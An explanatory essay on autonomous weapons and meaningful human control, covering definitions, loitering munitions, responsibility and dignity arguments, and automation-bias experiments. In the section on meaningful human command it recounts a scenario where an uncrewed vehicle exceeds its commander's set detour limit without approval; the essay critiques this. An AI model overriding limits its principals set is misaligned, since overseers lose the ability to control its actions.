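# Autonomous weapons and the ethical oversight of robotics and machine learning research

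## Autonomous weapons and the civilian research they draw on

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets on its own. People decide beforehand what kind of target it should attack and whether to launch it, but they don't decide which particular tank, radar or person it will strike, or when. Armed forces have had crude weapons of this sort for more than a century. Newer ones carry cameras and small computers, and use methods drawn partly from civilian robotics and machine learning.

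Most of the argument over the definition has taken place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that prohibits or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus and have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In November 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), they agreed to work out an international instrument over two years, without promising that it would be legally binding.

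The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) drafted the *Rolling text* (2025), which describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". To identify is to work out what a detected object is, to select is to choose it as the target, and to engage is to apply force to it. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, use nearly the same wording but include only "select" and "engage". The experts dropped "identify" in May 2025 and put it back that December. One worry is that a government could give a person a token part in one of the three functions and then claim that the weapon falls outside the definition. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the lawyer Aurel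 Sari argues for deleting "identify" again, because people always do part of the identifying when they specify, before launch, what the weapon is to look for.

That specification is the target profile, the set of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a kind of military vehicle, which a weapon might recognise by its outline, by how it appears to a heat sensor or radar, and by how fast and which way it is moving. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2020), a paper for the disarmament organisation Article 36, describes a process in which sensors produce data on the surroundings, an analysis tests the data against set conditions, and the weapon applies force at a particular time and place if the conditions are met. No person takes part in these steps.

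A profile describes how a target appears to a sensor, which may not match what makes it a lawful target. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, the political scientist Christian Enemark told a UK parliamentary committee that a camera system may pick out something with the size and shape of a rifle without any judgement of who is carrying it and why.

The UN's draft text on lethal autonomous weapons also covers weapons used only to damage objects or injure people, so the word "lethal" does little to narrow the definition. US policy, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) has published with annotations, likewise applies to both lethal and non-lethal force. This broad scope is sensible because the same munition may only wreck a radar or also kill the crew beside it, depending on who is nearby.

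A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. A landmine has a target profile, pressure on a plate, and it goes off without anyone choosing the victim. In 1979 the US Navy unveiled the Mark 60 CAPTOR, a mine anchored to the seabed that released a torpedo when its sensors confirmed a designated target within range. Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026), in *AI: Seek and Destroy*, complain that a definition broad enough for both the CAPTOR and a modern target-recognition system misses what AI has changed. They have a point about the risks, since a pressure plate does not sort objects into classes by probability. But the definition is based on a feature the two weapons share: the user does not know what the weapon will hit. Enemark notes that a weapon that contains AI is usually not autonomous, because the AI may do no more than help it fly.

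### Borderline cases

A remotely piloted drone can take off, navigate and land by itself and still fall outside the definition if a person picks the target and fires. The ICRC also leaves out weapons that only lock on to a target someone has already chosen.

Software that recommends targets to people is also excluded, since a person still orders the strike. This exclusion is more awkward because such software has featured heavily in recent wars. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), the security researcher Jean-Marc Rickli calls the Geneva agenda "very narrow" for leaving out much of AI's battlefield use.

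The ICRC counts automatic defences against missiles as autonomous weapons, or as weapons with an autonomous mode, along with the systems that protect vehicles from incoming projectiles. One example is the Phalanx gun, which the US Navy had fielded by 1978. It detects, tracks and destroys incoming anti-ship missiles without waiting for an order. Armed forces use these defences differently from munitions that roam over a battlefield. The defences fire at projectiles, and a human supervisor can cancel or suspend the attack.

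The Turkish firm STM advertises the Kargu as a small attack drone that an operator can fly by hand or leave to strike targets using onboard computer vision. The Chair of the expert group addressed weapons with both modes in September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its final report. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair said that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, a Kargu that performs as advertised is an autonomous weapon system even while an operator is flying it by hand.

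The Chair also distinguished a group of targets from a category of targets. If officers have found a particular column of tanks and send a weapon against it, people have selected the targets, even if the weapon works out which tank to hit first. If they send it to attack whatever tanks it finds in a valley, the weapon selects the targets.

Governments differ on where to draw the boundary. Enemark quotes a British definition under which an autonomous system must be capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any existing weapon could meet that standard, so a defence ministry can easily declare that it has no autonomous weapons.

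Military writers often describe the human role by its place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody is in a position to intervene. Carrer and colleagues match these terms to three levels in the Pentagon's 2023 policy: semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous. A weapon with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon system, because the strike goes ahead unless someone acts. The terms don't specify how much that person knows or how many seconds they have to act on it.

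### A loitering munition, step by step

The Harpy, made by the Israeli company IAI, is a loitering munition that attacks air-defence radars. A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area and destroys itself when it hits a target.

Before launch, people determine that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, assemble a library of the signals those radars emit, and set how confident a match must be. The weapon's time in the air and the area it may cover are also limited. Nobody needs to know where any radar is, or whether there is one.

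Once in the area, the Harpy orbits and scans for radar emissions. When its receiver picks up a signal, the onboard computer compares it with the library. If nothing matches, the aircraft keeps searching. If the match is good enough, it dives at the source, but breaks off if the radar stops emitting. It does all this without a communication link to an operator. Enemark points out that the weapon apparently cannot turn away if people unexpectedly come close to the radar.

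International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places its duties on people, not machines. People must direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions, including verifying the target.

The Harpy's users have difficulty with verification because there is no particular target to verify at launch. The ICRC holds that users must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. In the Lieber Institute article, Sari doubts that anyone can fully meet the duty to verify targets before launch. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object a sensor has just found is a launcher "rather than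 an ice-cream van". In Sari's view, the weapon must make that final check, and the people who deploy it remain legally responsible for how well it does so.

The risk depends on the target. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) considers it significantly lower for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon reaches it. The status of people is even harder to judge, because a wounded or surrendering soldier is no longer a lawful target, and the ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target humans.

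### Where the parts come from

The Harpy's way of finding targets owes little to recent civilian research, since matching radar signals is mostly a military specialty. Munitions that find their targets by camera draw more on civilian work. Rafael's SPICE-250, a guided weapon that Sari also discusses, has a mode that learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and matches them against what its seeker detects. Conn et al. (2025) write that autonomous functions are now "ubiquitous in modern weapons systems", including navigation, obstacle avoidance and target identification. Nearly every component of a camera-guided loitering munition has a civilian research literature behind it.

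An autonomous aircraft must first be able to navigate. Satellite positioning is cheap, but an enemy can jam it, and the aircraft must then work out its position from its own camera and motion sensors. The software follows fixed points from one image to the next, calculates how the camera must have moved, and builds a map while estimating the camera's position on it. Roboticists call the general problem simultaneous localisation and mapping. Researchers developed these methods for uses including self-driving cars, warehouse robots and headsets.

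Detection is a computer vision task. Developers train a neural network on many labelled images until it can draw a box around each object in a new image and attach a class and a confidence score. The target profile of such a weapon consists largely of what the network has learned and the confidence score at which the weapon may act. With different training images, the same method can produce a network that finds rocket launchers instead of delivery vans, but someone must do the work of collecting those images, often from above and in infrared.

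A detector handles each frame separately, so the weapon also needs tracking, which links the detections over time. The tracker predicts where the object will be in the next frame, compares the prediction with what the camera records, and corrects its estimate. Control engineers worked out the basic mathematics around 1960, and computer vision researchers have since added ways to find an object again after it passes behind a building. Traffic engineers and biologists who study animal movement use the same tools. A weapon has to track its target from detection until the strike, and if the tracker switches to a neighbouring vehicle, the warhead is directed at that vehicle instead.

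The weapon draws on motion planning and control theory to plan and follow its route. The planner searches for a route that covers the area, avoids obstacles and leaves enough power for the final dive, and the controller moves the motors and control surfaces to follow it. Some researchers now use reinforcement learning for these tasks, with software that improves through trial and error in simulation, and drone racing has been one of the test beds.

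Weapons that can swarm draw on research into multi-robot systems. Each aircraft follows rules about its neighbours' positions and searches part of the area, so the group can operate without a central controller and continue if it loses members. Engineers study the same rules for surveying crops or looking for missing people. Swarms are also harder to predict. The ICRC warns that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, which a commander could anticipate only as a range of probabilities.

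Much of this work circulates as open software that anyone can reuse, and most of the people who write it never deal with a weapons maker. A university's research ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board (IRB), must approve certain studies before they start and can demand changes or refuse. It mainly considers participants' safety and consent, so it may never review a project on tracking vehicles in aerial video.

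### What is in use in 2026

Accounts differ on how common autonomous weapons are, largely because they cover different weapons. By the ICRC's definition, such weapons are already in established use. Armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are a long-standing exception and have killed and injured many people. The November 2026 AFP report in Gulf News is about newer, AI-enabled weapons. It describes them as not yet widespread, though analysts say that Russia has deployed them in Ukraine and the United States in its attacks on Iran.

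The trend towards autonomy in weapons is clearer than the figures on it. According to the ICRC, armed forces are putting AI into targeting, developing swarms, and widening the kinds of target and the places where autonomous weapons are used. It cites loitering munitions as an example of the move from defence to attack. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2026 that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The French rear admiral Vincent Sebastien nevertheless expects autonomy to become a reality on the battlefield very quickly.

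What control must people keep over a weapon that picks its own targets? What oversight should apply to the research it draws on, much of which was intended for civilian uses such as cars or crop surveys?

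## What meaningful human control means

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from criticism of a British government promise. In March 2013 a minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, without human approval, if its software properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the two statements and argued that the promise meant little. Someone always sets some limits on what a weapon does, even if only by choosing where to switch it on, so every weapon is under some form of human control. The group asked the government to commit instead to *meaningful* human control over individual attacks.

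The group Article 36 listed three requirements for meaningful human control. The people who plan an attack need information about the target area, the likely effects, and why any particular object has been suggested as a target. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. One attack may strike several objects, but the group held that control is no longer meaningful once a weapon moves on to further attacks that each need to be considered anew.

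The idea spread quickly. In the same year Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war", as reported in IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. By May 2014 many governments at the Geneva talks had welcomed the phrase as a basis for discussion. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gives several reasons for its appeal. Diplomats could use the phrase without technical training or forecasts of what robots would be able to do, and they could read their own policy into it. Some took control to mean that an operator decides on every attack, while others thought careful design and testing could provide enough control with nobody watching.

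UNIDIR also noticed that people had begun to leave out what the control was over, which could be the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) applied the phrase to the selection and engagement of targets, which is broader than Article 36's "individual attacks". UNIDIR did not think the vagueness made the phrase unusable, since the law of war already contains undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". But armies and courts have had more than a century to work out what that term means, while governments disagree about what human control should involve in practice.

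The members of the CCW have endorsed the principle that people must retain responsibility for decisions on lethal force, but Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, write that this is "exactly where the international consensus stops". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, found that twelve years after the phrase "meaningful human control" appeared, it had no universally accepted definition and was not part of existing humanitarian law.

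One way to define meaningful human control is to look at how armed forces control their weapons now. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) did this in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* and arrived at three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the action is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have made effective control possible. Few current military practices would fail a standard built this way. Whether that is a merit depends on whether one thinks those practices are acceptable. Scharre had pointed out in 2014 that many uncontroversial weapons would fail one of the stricter standards proposed at the time. It is easier to choose between a strict standard and a lenient one after establishing what the control is for.

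### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument is older than the phrase. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned. Perhaps the machine calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow, a philosopher, asks who should face trial here. The argument runs:

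1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for these deaths if they warned the buyers of the machine's limits, or if it has learned from experience and now does things that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer for them either, because the order to launch did not settle whom the machine would kill.
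4. The machine cannot answer for them, because holding someone responsible implies that punishment is possible, and a machine cannot suffer.
5. So nobody can, and it is wrong to send such a machine to war.

Sparrow bases his first premise on respect. He argues that if nobody has to take responsibility for the decision to kill an enemy, we treat the enemy like vermin, and the dead soldier's relatives never learn who made the decision or why. The premise also has a practical basis, because prosecutors cannot act on war crimes for which no one is responsible.

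Most of the dispute is about whether the commander is responsible. When a shell lands off target, the officer who ordered the barrage takes responsibility, and armies would like to treat autonomous weapons the same way. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons of 2007 but argues that it breaks down as a machine's choices come to depend less on its orders and more on what it has learned. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control and too immature to bear the blame themselves. By Sparrow's reasoning, the Harpy leaves no gap in responsibility, because its signal library and settings determine what it does. A munition guided by a trained neural network is harder to classify, because it has no aims of its own but its makers can't predict exactly what it will do with an image unlike those it learned from.

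*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the argument as resting on an incoherent assumption. The machine in the example is certainly strange, since it must choose freely enough to excuse its commander but not freely enough to be blamed itself. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) make a more damaging objection by using the example of child soldiers against the argument. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, abducted children and armed them, and nobody doubts that he is responsible for the killings they carried out. Giving a lethal task to someone not quite competent to do it is at best negligent, and people are responsible for the results of their negligence.

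Simpson and Müller respond to the gap by proposing that we treat weapons as we treat bridges. Public authorities decide how reliable a bridge must be, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. If the bridge collapses under a seven-ton truck when the posted limit is five tons, the driver is responsible. The engineer is responsible if the concrete contained too much sand. If the worst flood in 300 years destroys the bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough was better spent elsewhere. For weapons, regulators would set the required reliability, engineers would build to it, and commanders would stay within the stated conditions of use. Some civilians would still die through failures for which no one is to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this provided that the civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human army, and that the risk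 is as low as the technology allows.

This refutes the claim that autonomous weapons necessarily leave a gap, but it assumes a good deal of control. Somebody has to know the weapon's failure rate in the place where it will be used, against an enemy who is trying to raise that rate, and the commander has to understand the limits well enough to stay within them. An advocate of meaningful human control could accept the whole scheme as a description of what they want.

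An easier way to close the responsibility gap is for a person of sufficiently high standing to accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, a "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. This answers the worry that blaming the officer is unfair, because the officer has agreed to the terms. It does much less for the people in the weapon's path, because accepting responsibility gives the officer no new means of preventing their deaths.

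### Dignity

A reliable enough machine, or a willing enough general, might dispose of the worry about responsibility. Some critics would still object, because they think it wrong to let a machine settle whether a human being lives, however well it does so. In Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, this becomes an argument about the attitude that a weapon conveys to the people it is used against. It can be put roughly like this:

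1. Soldiers may kill an enemy only in ways compatible with respect for the enemy as a person.
2. Accepted weapons carry out a decision that somebody has taken about the people they strike, and so can convey that respect.
3. When a weapon picks people out by a profile, nobody has taken such a decision about them, and sending it may even convey contempt.
4. So killing people this way is wrong, even when each victim was a lawful target.

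The obvious weakness of this argument is the contrast it draws between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response published under the same title in the same journal, calls the contrast illusory. Gunners who shell a map reference at night know nothing about the individuals there, and few people think artillery is wrong in itself.

Sparrow's 2007 article partly answers this objection. It condemned anti-personnel mines, arguing that no one takes responsibility for who dies, so some familiar weapons also fail the test. With artillery, someone at least decided to attack a particular place at a particular time because of who was thought to be there. This is a real difference from a weapon that waits for anyone who fits a profile, but it is one of degree, and it shrinks when a barrage covers a whole grid square.

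If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers would, a defender of the dignity argument would have to say that how people are killed matters more than the extra deaths, and the people at risk might disagree. The argument is strongest against autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants to ban. It offers little guidance on how closely anyone must supervise a weapon that targets unmanned radars.

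### Judgement and the law of war

Article 36 made a third argument for human control in its reply to the ministry's doctrine note. The rule of proportionality, which bans excessive civilian harm, has no formula, and lawyers disagree even about what counts as harm or military advantage, so applying it takes moral judgement. The group argued that such judgements must come from agents who are free to break the rule and choose to follow it, because the law's force comes from people repeatedly choosing to comply. A machine makes no such choice, and nobody would want to field one that was free to commit war crimes. If weapons made these judgements, the law would no longer be a structure of human moral decisions, even if the results looked acceptable.

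The ministry had treated proportionality as a hard problem for software, and in 2011 it expected artificial intelligence good enough to solve it in "less than 15 years", a period that has now roughly run out. Article 36 answered that better software would not help, because proportionality is not a computing problem. That answer has some force against a machine that weighs civilian lives by itself, but it does not address the more modest position that officers can do the weighing before launch, as the Harpy's users must, and then send a weapon that only matches signals.

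However, an officer's judgement about harm covers only what the officer could foresee when making it. It probably still holds after a weapon has searched open sea for an hour, but is less likely to hold after a day over a town, where schools have opened and closed and the front may have moved. The legal argument therefore supports limiting how long and how widely a weapon may search, and having a human weigh the harm beforehand. It does not show that a person must approve each strike.

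The three arguments thus lead to different requirements. To close the responsibility gap, someone must understand the weapon and answer for it, possibly from an office far away. To respect dignity, someone must make a decision about the people who are to die. Legal judgement must be recent enough to fit the facts. A government can sincerely endorse "meaningful human control" for one of these reasons while rejecting what the other two would require.

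### Tracking and tracing

The most influential attempt at a general theory starts from the philosophy of free will. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, borrow John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of what it takes for people to control their own actions. On that account, the process that leads to an action must respond to reasons, so that a strong enough reason to act otherwise would have changed the outcome. An agoraphobic who cannot leave the house even when they see someone outside who needs help lacks this kind of control. The process must also be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and apply both conditions to the whole arrangement of officers, operators, software and hardware.

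Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. To make this exact, they use a test that the philosopher Robert Nozick devised for knowledge. The system must get the present case right, but it must also be able to register children at the target if there were any, and their absence if there were none. Its behaviour must then change in the way that the relevant people's reasons require.

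They illustrate the test with an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies without error. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the software had learned to detect snow. It was tracking the wrong property, and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a network that had learned to find rocket launchers by the churned mud around them could mistake a tractor in mud for a launcher.

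The *tracing* condition requires at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, an officer can be responsible for a strike that happens hours after launch.

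Tracking and tracing each rule out weapons that the other would allow. A weapon that responds well to every morally important fact meets the tracking condition, but it fails tracing if nobody understands it and nobody regards it as theirs. It resembles a manipulated person, whose behaviour answers to someone else's reasons. If an engineer knows how crude a heat-seeking weapon is and freely accepts the blame for it, the weapon meets the tracing condition. It still fails tracking, because it will fly at an ambulance's engine whatever reasons its users have for sparing the ambulance.

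Tracing can also fail when everyone is competent and well-meaning. For example, a weapon's programmers may know its weaknesses but consider its use the army's responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as a responsibility gap because no one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. It can arise without a machine that has a will of its own, so it is a more ordinary danger than the one in Sparrow's story.

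Neither condition requires a person to press a button. Someone who merely presses a button when a light comes on is not in control, and Article 36 (2015) likewise told British parliamentarians that control must be more than pressing a button on a computer's instructions. A person can also be in control from a distance in time and space. The philosophers partly agree with the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who argued that NATO's targeting procedures, properly followed, keep an autonomous weapon under control even if no human takes part in the attack itself. They disagree with his assumption that existing procedures are good enough, because an official duty to weigh the relevant factors does not make a general able to do so. The general would have to consider whether the weapon can operate within the law on that battlefield, how likely the enemy is to tamper with it, how well its operators are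 trained, and whether anyone could shut it down in time.

The theory's weak point is the word "relevant", because the theory leaves open the moral question of which reasons a system must track. They need not be the operator's, and can instead be those of designers, legislators or policymakers. In one example, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law to gain an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this weapon *is* under meaningful human control, because it serves the commander's bad reasons. They therefore accept that control, though necessary for acceptable conduct, does not guarantee it.

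### Four properties to design for

Engineers cannot design a system from a phrase like "responsive to relevant moral reasons". In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to turn the two conditions into properties that a design team could work on.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues begin with limits on use. Makers of automated cars already specify an operational design domain, which is the roads, weather and traffic in which the car may drive itself. The researchers want a *moral* operational design domain, which also covers what the system ought not to do even where it can. For a weapon, the domain would specify an area, a period, a class of targets and the situations in which it must hold fire. The design would have to keep the weapon within those limits.

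The people and the software also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. In a car, the danger is that the driver thinks the car is steering when the software has handed control back to the driver. With a weapon, the danger might be that the operator takes "tank" to mean a crewed enemy tank, while the network also applies the label to wrecks and decoys.

Next comes a rule about people's positions. Nobody should carry more responsibility than they have authority, or more authority than they have ability:

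ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

The ability to control a system requires time and information as well as skill. If a car warns its driver only at the last second, the driver still has the authority to take over but not enough time to do it.

The last property is a set of explicit links between what the software does and what people decided. Anyone who makes a morally important choice about design or use should know at that moment that they are answerable for its effects. An investigator should also be able to trace a harm back to the decisions that led to it, which means keeping records of them. The team concedes that this asks for more than the original tracing condition, which was met if the right understanding existed somewhere in the chain, even if nobody could later find out where.

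The researchers identified these properties through structured brainstorming among engineers, philosophers and designers, then applied them to automated cars and hiring software, but not to weapons. They expect the boundaries of any moral domain to remain unclear because people disagree about morals. The list is best read as a set of questions for a design team.

### The account applied to four weapons

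A soldier who buries an anti-personnel mine understands it completely. The mine still fails on tracking because it goes off under a soldier, a child, or a farmer ten years after the war, whatever reasons anyone has for sparing them. Changing the surroundings can help. The Delft philosophers suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot cope with cyclists, and a fenced and guarded minefield works on the same principle. So does a limited active life, for which UNIDIR finds precedents in the 1907 Hague rules on unanchored sea mines and in the CCW's rules on mines delivered from a distance. But if an officer wants to kill whoever crosses a field, an ordinary mine will do that. On the reasoning about the lawless commander, the mine would then count as controlled, and the objection to it would have to come from the law.

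The Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, does well on meaningful human control even though it fires by itself. Little except a missile flies low and fast at a warship, so a crude target profile picks out nearly the right things. The surrounding sea is mostly empty, and the crew know the system and can stop it. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* that many states use such modes because several missiles arriving at once could overwhelm a human crew. The control comes from the setting and the crew's knowledge, with very little exercised in the seconds before firing. The same gun in the same mode could fail the standard in a crowded strait with airliners overhead.

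The Harpy, a loitering munition, tracks one relevant fact, whether a hostile type of radar is transmitting, and misses others, such as people walking up to the radar. It may satisfy both conditions if sent for a short time over an area that its users have good reason to think is empty of civilians. It does not satisfy both over a city, because it cannot detect the facts that would give its users reason to call off the strike. A camera-guided munition can detect a wider range of facts but is harder to vouch for. Its developers would have to show that the network responds to the launcher and not to the mud, and an officer would have to understand that evidence well enough to rely on it. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that a robot starting attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control.

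A system in which an operator approves targets from a machine's list is not an autonomous weapon, but the tracking condition still applies to the person and the software together. To meet it, the operator would have to refuse approval if a house on the list were full of civilians. An operator who has no time to look, or no information beyond the list, would not refuse, so the human step changes nothing. Sparrow described a version of this problem in 2007, in fighter pilots whose screens show icons that a computer has already sorted into friend and foe. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a civilian equivalent, in which a manager signs off on hiring software's recommendations and so has authority over the decision without the ability to control it. Experiments on automation bias address how often people behave this way. If they do, a target list that a human approves may be under less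 human control than a Phalanx that fires without human approval.

### Human judgement and human command

The United States has never adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". Its directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liu and Xu report that American criticism of the phrase has centred on its subjectivity and ambiguity. "Appropriate" is hardly less subjective, but replacing control with judgement does change the meaning, because a commander can exercise careful judgement in deciding to launch a weapon and have no means of influencing it afterwards.

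The American wording therefore allows a weapon that searches a wide area without a radio link and attacks several targets in turn, provided that a commander judged this appropriate. Article 36 would forbid that weapon, because each new attack needs its own consideration. Tracking would forbid some weapons that an officer could approve after careful judgement, such as one whose network has learned the wrong property without anyone noticing. That weapon does not respond to what matters, even though the officer's judgement was sound on the evidence.

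Designers alone can satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions. Suppose engineers fixed every setting of a defensive gun, understood it fully and accepted responsibility for it, and the crew had no say in how it worked. That could count as meaningful human control, but it would not meet the American standard, which assigns the judgement to commanders and operators.

A more recent proposal, *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), would drop the word "control". It starts from situations in which watching a machine is pointless because there are many machines at once, events move too fast for a person to follow, or nothing happens for weeks at sea. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what doctors may do to them once they can no longer decide. In an "advance control directive", commanders and experts would decide beforehand, without time pressure, what a weapon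 may do in various circumstances. They would prepare by working through simulations, slowed down for fast weapons and sped up for slow ones. Devitt proposes the method but does not work out the prohibitions and limits for each weapon.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) base the idea on mission command, an existing military practice in which a superior sets an operation's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. They want to extend this practice to machines, and their reasons deserve serious consideration. An enemy can jam the link on which continuous supervision depends, and a force that waits for human reactions may lose to one that doesn't. They also think it paradoxical to buy an autonomous system and then forbid it to act autonomously.

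Part of the disagreement is about what the term means. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator has "direct oversight and intervention", which is much narrower than the Delft theory's conditions of tracking and tracing. That theory already allows orders given beforehand, if the weapon responds to the reasons behind them and someone understands the consequences of giving them.

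To illustrate command working as it should, Hepworth and colleagues tell a story about an uncrewed vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to report back, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, the way round would add 7 per cent, and the vehicle's request for guidance doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander's overriding purpose was to save the soldier's life. The approval arrives when it is already partway round.

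Such latitude may well be acceptable in an ambulance, but it would let a weapon pass a limit on its own reading of what its commander wanted, and strike before anyone could object. Article 36's requirements exclude this, as does the American directive, under which weapons must be designed to break off or get further input from an operator if they cannot complete an engagement within their set limits. The tracking condition alone might permit it, since the machine is responding to the weightier of its commander's reasons, but the tracing condition would not be met unless somebody had understood beforehand that the machine might treat the limit as optional. An advance directive could address the problem by marking some limits as ones the machine may never relax, whatever the purpose of the mission. Such a clause would fit easily into Devitt's version, which treats the directive as an explicit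 contract, but less easily into the version built on mission command, which is largely meant to allow departures from orders when circumstances change.

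## Whether human approval amounts to control

Under the tracking condition, an operator who must approve each strike is in control only if they would usually refuse a bad recommendation. To recognize one, they need time to look at the target. They also need information from outside the system that proposed the target, because a recommendation will nearly always agree with the data behind it. They need to know which mistakes the system tends to make, such as taking a tractor for a rocket launcher. Finally, they need the authority to refuse without harming their career, and few enough cases to examine every target carefully.

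A person approving a strike needs both time and information, and plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of the other. An officer with a whole day to decide can't tell from a five-year-old photograph that a barracks has become a clinic, and an officer with live video may not notice in ten seconds. The more decisions an officer has to approve, the less time and information each one tends to get. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a person approve each decision is the strongest form of oversight, but it "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput".

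An officer can also approve or reject only the targets on the list. According to a commentary on the defence website War on the Rocks (2026), AI can narrow the options "long before a commander is aware a choice has been made". The officer could turn down every bad target and still never see the alternatives that the software left out.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. To test for it, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, after giving an answer, they received a recommendation from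 an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The differences are modest, though, and the switching rate measures reliance, so it includes people who were right to accept a correction.

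Later, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer. They estimated that a cadet would switch to the AI's advice 8.3 per cent of the time when it was wrong, and a civilian 18.2 per cent. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested AI as for one still in testing, while civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both.

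The cadets were better at the task to begin with. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce. The statistical model adjusts for this, but it can't show that military training made the difference, and Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have proved it.

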